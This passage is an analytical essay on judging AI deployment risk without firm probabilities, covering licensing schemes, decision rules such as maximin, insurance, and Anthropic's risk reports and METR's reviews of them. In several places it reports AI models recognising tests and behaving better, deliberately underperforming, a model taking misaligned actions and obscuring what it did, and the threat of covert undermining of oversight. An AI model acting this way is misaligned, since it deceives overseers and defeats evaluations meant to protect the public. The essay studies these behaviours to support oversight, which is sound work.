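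In their model, a provider pays a fee to enter and chooses a licence, which determines how much it can earn from its test results. The regulator wants every compliant provider, and no other, to expect to earn more than the fee. Singh and colleagues proved that such a scheme exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions of test results form a closed, convex set. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, so a system exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant. "Convex" means any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant.

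Convexity is needed because randomly switching between two systems only averages their expected earnings. If neither system can recover the fee, a provider that switches between them can't either. So if the rules count this mixture as compliant, the regulator must either exclude a compliant provider or offer a licence that lets in at least one of the bad systems.

A checklist of safety requirements can easily have this flaw. Suppose a regulator allows at most one harmful cybersecurity answer and one harmful biology answer per 100,000 requests. One model gives no harmful cybersecurity answers but 1.5 harmful biology answers per 100,000, and a second does the reverse. Both models fail, but a provider that sends each request to one of them at random averages 0.75 harmful answers of each kind and passes, although its users receive as many harmful answers in total. A limit on the combined number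 that excluded both models would also exclude the mixture.

In a simulation with three prohibited distributions, Singh and colleagues found that a provider could obtain a licence by mixing them if the regulator tested against each one separately. The mixture failed when the regulator tested against every combination of the three. Regulators can always make the prohibited set convex by expanding it in this way, but they will then exclude some providers that meet the original requirements. A limit on a single average, such as the overall rate of harmful answers, avoids the problem.

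The scheme places the burden of proof on the provider, as British safety law does, and the regulator does not need to know how the system works. But it deters only providers that respond to expected profit, and although it caps what they can earn from a licence, it does not make them pay for a catastrophe. And if a model detects the tests and behaves better in them, a non-compliant provider can get the same licence as a compliant one.

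## The case for deciding without probabilities

A developer that reports a range of probabilities has to justify its upper end. If the model may have recognised the tests, the evidence may not support any upper end below 1, and a range of 0 to 1 is little help in choosing what to do. Some economists and philosophers think people in this position should stop looking for a probability. A developer can still compare what could happen under each option and how much of it could be undone.

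### Knight and Keynes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) tried to explain why businesses make profits. He argued that if firms knew the odds of every outcome, they could spread their losses over many ventures and count them as an ordinary cost, and competition would leave no profit. Profit therefore had to come from outcomes whose odds nobody knew.

Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases where the odds can be calculated from first principles, as with a die, or found by counting similar cases, as an insurer does with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases with "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances", such as a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, who has to rely on an estimate. Releasing a new frontier model is more like enlarging the factory. The developer can count millions of refusals, but few earlier deployments resemble this one closely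 enough to show how often a deployment ends in disaster.

Knight thought a manufacturer would still judge how likely a venture was to succeed, and how far to trust that judgement, even when he could not measure the uncertainty. Knight did not conclude that people should do without probabilities. He even wrote that in a single isolated case, whether the uncertainty is measurable does not affect how people act. It matters when somebody wants to pool many cases, as insurers do.

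Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, saw no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years. "We simply do not know," he wrote. He distinguished such cases from roulette, which he did not consider uncertain in this sense, and from the weather, which he considered only moderately so. People had to act anyway, so they assumed that the future would resemble the present, that current prices and opinions were correct, and that the majority knew better than they did. Keynes thought these conventions flimsy and liable to collapse. A developer assumes the future will resemble the present when it treats a year without incidents as evidence about a more capable model, and it defers to the majority when it judges its own risk by what competitors have released.

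Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, explains that Keynes saw quantifiable risk as the special case and uncertainty as a matter of degree. On this reading, a developer with weak evidence is in a normal situation and can still have better or worse grounds for its beliefs.

Bayesians reply that anyone who acts has chosen as if they held some probability. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts this but thinks it proves little, since an observer could also infer probabilities from the way his two Labradors react to cars and strangers. In another example, which he borrows from the social theorist Jon Elster, an interviewer could get a political scientist to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it. The example shows that a sincerely stated probability can be useless for making decisions,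 but not what to use instead when a decision can't be postponed.

### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that do not fit a sceptic's view that people behave as though they had probabilities, whatever they claim to know.

Urn I holds 100 balls, some red and some black, in an unknown proportion. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on within either urn, but they would rather draw from Urn II whichever colour they bet on.

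If these choices reflected probabilities, red and black would each have a probability below 1/2 in Urn I. But the two must add up to 1, so no probabilities fit the choices. The urn with 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones leads to the same contradiction.

People who prefer betting on "red" to "blue", but on "not red" to "not blue", violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because yellow pays the same under both bets in each pair and should not affect which one they prefer. Ellsberg found that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage himself, kept to their choices after reconsidering them in light of the axioms. Letting people see a sample of two or four balls from Urn I made little difference. The choices also contradict Knight, who thought that someone who did not know the proportions would have to bet as if the chances were equal.

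Ellsberg attributed the choices to "ambiguity", which is high when information is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. Evidence about opaque models often has all three problems. But the urn choices only partly support deciding without probabilities. The bets all have the same best and worst outcomes, so someone who considered only the worst outcome would be indifferent between them. In Ellsberg's account, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

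A developer could do this too. Suppose its best estimate of p is 0.005, but it has little confidence in that estimate and thinks p could reasonably be as high as 0.02. If it gives the estimate three quarters of the weight and the higher figure one quarter, it will act as if p were 0.00875. It will then buy the safeguard, which it would not have bought based on the estimate alone.

Ambiguity aversion may also be weaker than its reputation suggests. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the odds at which people became indifferent between bets with known and unknown probabilities, and found ambiguity aversion to be only a secondary phenomenon. In any case, how people bet on urns cannot settle how a company should treat a £10 billion harm.

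### Outcomes nobody can list

Ellsberg's subjects at least knew which colours of ball they might draw. John Kay and Mervyn King use "radical uncertainty" for situations where people cannot list the possible outcomes. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* imagines somebody 200 years ago asking whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023. Even if they considered every science they knew of and every future science they could imagine, they would very probably miss computer science.

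The principle that all possibilities should be treated as equally likely gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided up. If they are "disaster" and "no disaster", the chance of a disaster is 1/2. If they are "cyberattack", "epidemic", "escaped model" and "no disaster", it is 3/4. Sunstein, citing Kay and King, calls this principle essentially arbitrary.

An incomplete list of outcomes is also a problem for decision rules that don't use probabilities, because people can't compare worst cases they don't know about. Sunstein mostly sets this problem aside and focuses on cases where people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

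### Maximin and the precautionary principle

The best-known rule for those cases is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. If you choose A, you will either receive $100 or be shot, and if you choose B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. B seems wise if you have no idea how likely any of these outcomes is, but you might prefer A if you knew that A was almost certain to pay and B was almost certain to bring the slap.

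The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in his theory of justice but thought it suited only situations that meet three conditions. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gaining more than the minimum the rule guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held to the highest degree.

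Gardiner uses Rawls's conditions to make the precautionary principle, which HSE applies to poorly understood dangers, more precise. He would take precautions against the worst case whenever those conditions hold and the threat is realistic. But as Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already roughly judged its probability.

In the safeguard example, the condition about gains is the hardest to settle. The public might care very little about the £100 million if most of it goes to the developer's shareholders, while the developer cares about it a great deal. The two could apply Gardiner's principle honestly and still disagree about whether it covers the case.

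Economists have objected that only someone infinitely risk-averse would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this objection is wrong when people have no probabilities at all, because it assumes that they can weigh a small chance of disaster against a large chance of gain. He accepts that it has some merit when the probability is bounded. For example, if everyone agrees that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin could still require them to give up a great deal to eliminate it.

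### Maximin and the safeguard

The safeguard sometimes stops the harm and sometimes fails, so the developer could face any of three situations. The table gives the results in millions of pounds.

| Situation | Deploy without safeguard | Deploy with safeguard | Do not deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm would occur anyway | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| The safeguard would stop the harm | −9,900 | 60 | 0 |
| The safeguard would fail to stop the harm | −9,900 | −9,940 | 0 |

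The worst outcome is −£9.90 billion without the safeguard, −£9.94 billion with it, and zero if the developer stays out of the market. Maximin therefore forbids deployment. Many people would accept that conclusion for a harm this large.

Maximin also ranks deploying with the safeguard below deploying without it, because in the last row the developer has spent £40 million for no benefit. This ranking is very hard to defend, because it gives no weight to the middle row, where the safeguard makes the developer and the public £9.96 billion better off. Maximin would also reject a safeguard that cost £1 and stopped the harm 999,999 times in a million.

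The rule goes wrong in the example because it ignores the fact that the safeguard halves p, which the developer knows even though nobody can say what p is. Maximising the worst expected value over a range of values for p uses that information, and favours the safeguard over deploying without it even if p could be anything from 0 to 1.

Maximin works better for safeguards that limit the size of a harm. If the £40 million bought a measure that capped the damage at £5 billion, the worst outcome of deployment would improve from −£9.90 billion to −£4.94 billion. A developer following the rule could therefore choose to restrict how many computers an AI agent can reach, but reject training that makes the agent less likely to attack any of them.

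Minimising regret also works without probabilities if regret is the gap between an actual outcome and the best available one. Suppose the developer has decided to deploy and is choosing only whether to buy the safeguard. Its largest possible regret is the £40 million if it buys and £9.96 billion if it doesn't, so it buys. But the same rule would have it buy any safeguard that cost less than £5 billion, including one that worked once in a million times. At the same price, a nearly perfect safeguard and a nearly useless one have the same possible outcomes, so telling them apart requires some idea of how often each one works.

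Sunstein recommends a less rigid approach than maximin. A regulator should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other outcomes, and how much would be given up by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but Sunstein would consider allowing it if the possible loss is not serious.

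His questions still depend on probability, but in a weaker form. With only those two outcomes, allowing the technology has the higher expected value unless the loss is more than 99.5% likely, and few regulators would need a precise estimate to rule that out. The choice between deploying without the safeguard and not deploying depends on whether p is above or below 1%. A developer that can say only that p is between 0.001% and 2% does not know which is the case.

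The same difficulty limits break-even analysis, which Sunstein suggests for bounded uncertainty. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator can adopt it without knowing more. The method doesn't work for the £40 million safeguard, because its cost falls within the range of expected harm it might avert.

### Robust and reversible choices

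An alternative to planning for the worst case is to choose the most robust option, the one that gives an acceptable result over the widest range of conditions. If a developer will accept any expected value above zero, it can deploy without the safeguard for any p below 0.010, or with the safeguard for any p below 0.012, so using the safeguard is more robust. If it insists on an expected value of at least £50 million, the limits are 0.005 without the safeguard and 0.002 with it, so deploying without the safeguard is more robust. The developer doesn't have to judge which values of p are likely, but it does have to decide the lowest expected value it would accept.

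*Freerolls and binds* advises policymakers to look for "freerolls", a poker term for a choice that can gain something and lose nothing. Safeguards with no downside are rare, but some come close. If something goes wrong, a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) once it has published them. The developer may give up very little by keeping the ability to withdraw the model.

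Waiting is another way to keep options open. Sunstein observes that as people learn more, ignorance can turn into uncertainty, and uncertainty into measurable risk. Until 2023, the US government's guidance on regulatory analysis told agencies to consider deferring a decision when data were lacking, but also warned that delay has costs. An agency often cannot weigh those costs against the benefits of waiting, because the comparison requires the missing information. A developer should also ask whether it would learn anything by waiting, because six more months of tests that the model can recognise as tests might tell it nothing new.

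### Reserves against what a model omits

People who distrust their forecasts can keep something in reserve. Keynes thought this was why they held wealth as money, which earns nothing. He called the desire to hold money a "barometer" of their distrust of their own calculations about the future, and thought the interest they demanded for parting with it measured their disquiet.

The Bank of England's capital rules reflect a similar distrust. Banks calculate value at risk (VaR), the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as in one ten-day period in a hundred. Their models leave out some risks, often because there is too little price history. Under the framework for "risks not in VaR" in the Bank's 2013 guidance on market risk, a bank must identify the risks its model omits or captures badly and hold capital against them. Where a VaR calculation is not appropriate, the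 bank uses a stress test to estimate its loss in a severe event and holds at least that much capital. It cannot reduce the total by assuming that the omitted risks will offset one another.

This framework still uses probability, since supervisors expect a stress test to be at least as conservative as the model is for comparable risks. But a bank that lacks the data to model a risk cannot count that risk as zero. Each gap costs money, which gives the bank a reason to close it.

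Suppose an AI regulator made the developer hold £2 billion against the unmeasured harm, at a cost of 5% a year. For a one-year deployment, the reserve would cost £100 million and cancel the developer's gain. If the regulator halved the reserve for developers that added the safeguard, the developer would pay £40 million for the safeguard and £50 million for the reserve, and keep £10 million. That would give it a reason to buy the safeguard, even though nobody had estimated p.

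Somebody would still have to choose the £2 billion figure, which covers only a fifth of the possible harm. Money can also compensate people for a financial loss but cannot reverse a death. A bank that reports more omissions must hold more capital, so supervisors cannot simply trust it to find them all.

Reserves can also pay for a pause in training. Anthropic once committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause if safety required it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the company later removed this commitment from its framework, although it still promised to pause if it could not meet its own safety standard.

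### Precaution among AI developers and insurers

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, without having established that the model needed them. The safeguards were meant for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In July, as a similar precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

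Neither company followed maximin, which would have kept both systems off the market. They assumed a capability was present until they could show it was absent, and added safeguards that still let them sell the product. Neither step required a probability. In the later laboratory trial, novices with language models did no better on the core tasks than novices with only the internet. The precaution may therefore have been unnecessary for novices, but nobody could have known that in May 2025, and the trial did not test trained biologists.

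The strictness of the presumption depends on what evidence a developer accepts for ruling out a capability. If one poor test result is enough, the presumption gives little protection. Collman and colleagues argue that tests show only the minimum a model can do, because users may later get more from it with better tools or further training, and because a capable model may deliberately underperform.

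In 2025 several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from business policies. Berkley's wording would exclude claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

These exclusions don't show that the risk is large. Insurers pool risks, which works when their customers' losses are mostly independent. If thousands of firms rely on one model and it fails, they may all claim at once. An insurer that can't estimate the chance of this can exclude it from coverage, which leaves the risk with its customers and anyone they harm. Other companies have begun to insure AI, so insurers disagree about whether the risk is insurable.

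### Scenario-writing and underwriting

Insurers have had to assess unprecedented losses before. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the US Treasury sends them hypothetical attack scenarios and asks how much each would cost them. One scenario specifies a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, the radioactive material in it and the wind direction.

Carpenter and colleagues want to do this regularly for AI, using a method they call "dark speculation". One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, such as a terrorist using an AI model to help make a nerve agent for an attack on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. The organisers combine these estimates with what they know about real disasters, publish the result and commission another story.

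The underwriters' independence lets them treat a frightening story as very improbable, which guards against panic. A good story also includes a point where somebody could have prevented the disaster, so it may suggest a safeguard.

The paper models how much analysts underestimate losses if they study only past events. Suppose a kind of disaster that has not yet happened would occur λ times a year on average and do damage ξ each time. If analysts who don't speculate systematically still have a chance π of taking it into account, they will underestimate the expected annual loss by (1 − π)λξ on average. For a £10 billion disaster with a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year and a 30% chance of being taken into account, the average underestimate is £7 million a year.

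This result assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this for a disaster that has never happened. Experts can also err in the same direction, as the virologists did when they forecast how much language models would help novices in the laboratory.

The method ends with probabilities, so it only partly fits the view that people should decide without them. It helps that view mainly by adding outcomes to consider. Maximin can take account of a disaster only once someone has thought of it, and a story gives regulators something definite to prepare for. Carpenter and colleagues warn against imposing the harshest regulation merely because somebody has imagined the end of the world. They also think some stories may have to stay secret, because a misaligned model could use them to choose a plan its overseers have not considered.

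### Whether precaution forbids everything

Almost any activity could contribute to a disaster, so a strict precautionary principle seems to forbid almost everything. It can even forbid precautions. Suppose the developer's system finds flaws in hospital software, and withholding it could allow a cyberattack that does £12 billion of damage. If that is the worst outcome of either choice, then under maximin the developer should deploy. Anyone who can describe a worse disaster that deploying could cause can reverse that conclusion.

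Sunstein makes a similar point about pandemics. Eliminating the worst case might require people to stay at home today, tomorrow and the day after. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would also sacrifice large gains in health, safety and wealth. He notes that defenders of maximin once applied it to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and he thinks those examples now look badly out of date.

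Gardiner can answer that the principle applies only when the threat is realistic and people care little about what they give up. These conditions keep the principle from being absurd but open it to the complaint that it is trivial, since hardly anyone objects to removing a possible catastrophe when it means giving up almost nothing. Sunstein considers this the weakest objection to maximin, but he agrees that real policies seldom meet the second condition.

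The cost of safeguards also adds up when there are many hazards. One £40 million safeguard leaves the developer with £60 million of its gain, but three would cost £120 million and leave it with a loss even if no harm occurred. The developer would have to choose among the safeguards, and it could not determine from the possible outcomes alone which hazard was most likely.

Precaution is most convincing when it requires little sacrifice or is easy to reverse, and when doing nothing carries no comparable danger. Extra protection for a model that might help someone build a weapon can meet these conditions. A permanent ban on a useful system usually does not, and its supporters need at least a rough judgement that the danger is likely enough to justify the loss.

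### Ignorance as an excuse

A developer could also use uncertainty to justify carrying on, arguing that it can't be blamed for failing to measure a risk nobody can know. Collman and colleagues found signs of this attitude in five developers' safety frameworks published by early 2025. The researchers write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and think artificial superintelligence would most probably end in disaster.

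Anthropic acknowledged in its framework that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous, but left it out of its commitments because the capability was not well enough understood. Meta considered a catastrophe only if its staff could identify a causal pathway to it and define a scenario they could simulate. In these policies, both companies gave the least attention to the most poorly understood risks. Collman and colleagues compare developers to people crossing a minefield, who need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for the ones they cannot yet detect. They found that the frameworks dealt best with risks that developers can already detect and largely neglected those they cannot.

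Their remedy is to publish probabilities, even for dangers that nobody has thought of. A developer could, for example, report a 5% chance of catastrophe through pathways it has not anticipated. They think an order-of-magnitude guess is far more informative than no estimate, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for different action from a 0.2% chance. Their criticism of the frameworks supports people who distrust developers' claims to understand the risk, but their remedy supports the case for estimating the risk anyway.

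People who reject such guesses need another way to make ignorance costly. Suppose a regulator requires the £40 million safeguard only when a developer's tests find a dangerous capability. A developer that doesn't test for the capability will save £40 million. If the regulator instead requires the safeguard unless the developer can rule the capability out, the developer can avoid the cost only by testing well enough to convince somebody else.

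## Whether outsiders can check a disclosure without numbers

A developer's tests can convince outsiders only if those outsiders can examine the reasoning, and they usually have only what the developer publishes. Anthropic publishes long reports on the risk from its models and states most of its conclusions in words. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. The reports, the reviews and the errors found later show how much outsiders can check without being given a probability.

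### From "very low" to "low"

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage from the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025, mainly Claude Opus 4. They defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think this was enough, so they also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one by one. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

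The Opus 4 risk report was given that name because it described the level of risk its writers thought existed. It did not argue, as a safety case might, that the company had achieved a level fixed in advance. A critic could dispute the description but could not say that Opus 4 had failed to meet a required level, because nobody had set one.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, made risk reports a regular requirement in February 2026. The company now publishes one every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the previous version, Anthropic had committed to reducing its models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3 separates Anthropic's plans for itself from its recommendations for the industry, because the company thinks that if careful developers pause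 alone, the least careful will set the pace.

On misalignment, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. It does not say what makes an argument strong. It acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and thinks third parties should eventually judge whether the arguments are adequate.

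| Report | Main models | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Sabotage report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Mythos Preview report, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic disclosed that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions had actively obscured what they were doing. The company did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. It thought the risk had gone up, but considered the next rating on its scale too strong, so it kept "very low" and added a qualification.

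By August its most capable model was Model 2, which it had no plans to release, Axios reported. Even after the cybersecurity incidents, it thought its arguments would "likely still support" a "very low" rating, according to The Next Web, but it raised the rating because it had become less sure of them.

Raising a risk estimate is a reasonable response to doubt about the analysis behind it. In an earlier example, a developer was only 90% confident in an analysis that gave a probability of 0.001, and its overall estimate was about eleven times as high. But Anthropic's readers cannot tell whether its own estimate rose by a factor of eleven or by 10%.

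### The argument behind the August rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out eight claims about misalignment. The company defines the total risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations, after allowing for whatever harm its safeguards prevent. It then divides this total into three parts:

total risk = risk from listed pathways + risk from unlisted pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment.

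The listed pathways are the eight routes to catastrophe, such as hidden back doors in code. Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately put into a model, for example by tampering with its training data.

Anthropic divides the listed risk again by type of misalignment. Misalignment is "known" if the company has reason to think it is there. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would affect the model's behaviour across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each type,

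risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × fraction of that harm left unmitigated.

The table shows how Anthropic rates these factors.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Likely, by definition | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low, with less confidence | Likely |

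Even without numbers, this layout lets a reader see which claims matter most. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic does not rate the harm and is only mildly confident of preventing it, so its conclusion that the risk is low depends almost entirely on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Mowshowitz accepts that claim but rejects the one about preventing harm. If pervasive misalignment existed, it would already have escaped detection, and he doubts that Anthropic would then have stopped the harm.

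A reader can also check whether the ratings are consistent. The total risk cannot be smaller than its largest part. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", so the total must be at least "low" even if the listed risk is "very low", as Mowshowitz also noticed. The total therefore could not have stayed at "very low", whether or not the incidents had made Anthropic less sure of its arguments.

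It is harder to check how the claims support one another. Anthropic gives four arguments that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It thinks such misalignment is "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, and "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment. It also thinks the current models' training is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment, and that the misalignment is "unlikely" given its alignment assessment.

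Suppose a reader starts with even odds and thinks each of the four arguments divides the odds of pervasive misalignment by three. If the arguments are independent, they reduce the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If they all depend on one doubtful assumption, they may reduce the odds little more than a single argument, which would leave the probability at 25%.

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The right answer for the reader's example is therefore between 1.2% and 25%, and the words "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" don't narrow that range.

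### What the words leave open

The developer in the safeguard example could split p in a similar way, by asking how likely the model is to be dangerously misaligned, how likely this is to lead to the £10 billion harm if nothing prevents it, and how likely the existing safeguards are to fail. Suppose it publishes the answer "low" to all three and deploys without the £40 million safeguard.

If "low" means between 0.01 and 0.1, then p is between 0.01³ and 0.1³, or between one in a million and one in a thousand. The developer is right to leave out the safeguard anywhere in that range. But if "low" can mean as much as 0.25, p could be as high as 0.25³, or about 0.016, and at that value the developer should not deploy at all. Two readers could therefore accept the disclosure but disagree about the decision because they interpret "low" differently.

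The ends of the first range are improbable if the factors vary independently. If each factor is also equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, their product has a 95% chance of lying between about 1 in 290,000 and 1 in 3,400. However, one mistake could easily affect several factors. If the model is better at deception than the developer believes, the developer's tests are more likely to have missed misalignment and the safeguards are more likely to fail. The factors would then be high together, and p would be close to the top of the range.

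### How people read verbal probabilities

Even the people who choose a phrase may mean different things by it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had in mind a chance of about 65%. When he later asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent described this in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

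Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. According to The Next Web, the decision to raise the misalignment rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Outsiders cannot tell whether these people disagreed about the risk or about the meaning of "very low".

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked 223 volunteers to put numbers on phrases from the IPCC's likelihood scale, which they read in sentences from an IPCC report. The volunteers' answers varied widely, were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and depended partly on their politics and beliefs about climate change. People who saw a numerical range next to each phrase understood it better.

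In 2014, Budescu and colleagues published a repeat of the experiment with about 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. They found the same pattern everywhere. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but most people put it at around 70%. If readers also interpret small probabilities as closer to 50%, they will take "very low" to mean a larger risk than the developer intended.

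A glossary probably wouldn't solve this. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle, Hannah Fraser and colleagues tested American intelligence agencies' official phrases for probability on 924 people. People's interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time on average when the numerical range appeared in brackets after each phrase, compared with 32% when they saw no numbers. Putting the ranges behind a link or in a pop-up box helped much less.

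These experiments probably understate how hard it is to interpret verbal descriptions of catastrophic risks. The IPCC and the intelligence agencies had defined their phrases, so researchers could count the misreadings. If a developer has never decided what range "low" covers, there is no intended range for readers to work out.

### METR's reviews

A reviewer with access to private evidence can check more than a disclosure's wording. For the pilot, Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal team evidence that was not in the report, along with the passages removed from the public version, and asked them whether the removals were appropriate. Both reviewers agreed with the overall rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues say they largely agreed with the reviews. The drafting and review led them to revise their account of the threats substantially, and contributed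 to changes in how the company trains its models, which were meant to make the models' written reasoning reflect their behaviour more faithfully.

METR (2026) then reviewed two versions of the report on Opus 4.6, the February 11 version and a revision it received on March 3. It used public and private evidence, including its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete.

The reviewers were much less satisfied with another part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger that AI could automate research and development and so speed up dangerous technologies. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from this as very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR had already updated this review to account for changes it expected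 Anthropic to make to the public report. METR objected to the support for the rating, which is different from saying that the risk was higher. A reviewer could make that objection to a report with or without numbers.

In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D "low". METR agreed with that rating in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

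| METR's review | Evidence METR could use | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Unredacted report and additional evidence | Rating right, some arguments doubtful |
| Automated research, February report | Report and other private material | Conclusion not adequately supported |
| Misalignment, August report | Internal version of the report only | Risk low, methods questionable |
| Automated research, August report | Private report and extensive internal data | Risk low, early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |

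The third review in the table, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had the weakest basis, because the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the review as questioning the report's methods while affirming that the risk is low. Reviewers who see only the report can test whether its argument is coherent, but they have to take its facts on trust.

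METR had far better access for the November review, but the public did not. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on points where experts might disagree.

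Some critics think that trust is misplaced. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks rules like those for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from such reviews.

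METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that METR is candid, but not that it has authority over the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but according to Gyges, Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR.

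The company's own governance can also provide for outside checks. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). When the August report came out, the trust had not requested a review of it.

Before publishing the August report, Anthropic also gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model described the misalignment section as candid and largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among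 the most informative about its models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

This is weak evidence for the rating, because a misaligned model might not review its own assessment honestly. The criticisms are more useful, because outsiders can learn from them that a relevant incident exists and ask about it.

### Errors that surfaced late

Reviews by METR and others did not prevent serious omissions. Anthropic uses filters to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The company also did not record flagged conversations there, so its ordinary checks would not have revealed the gap.

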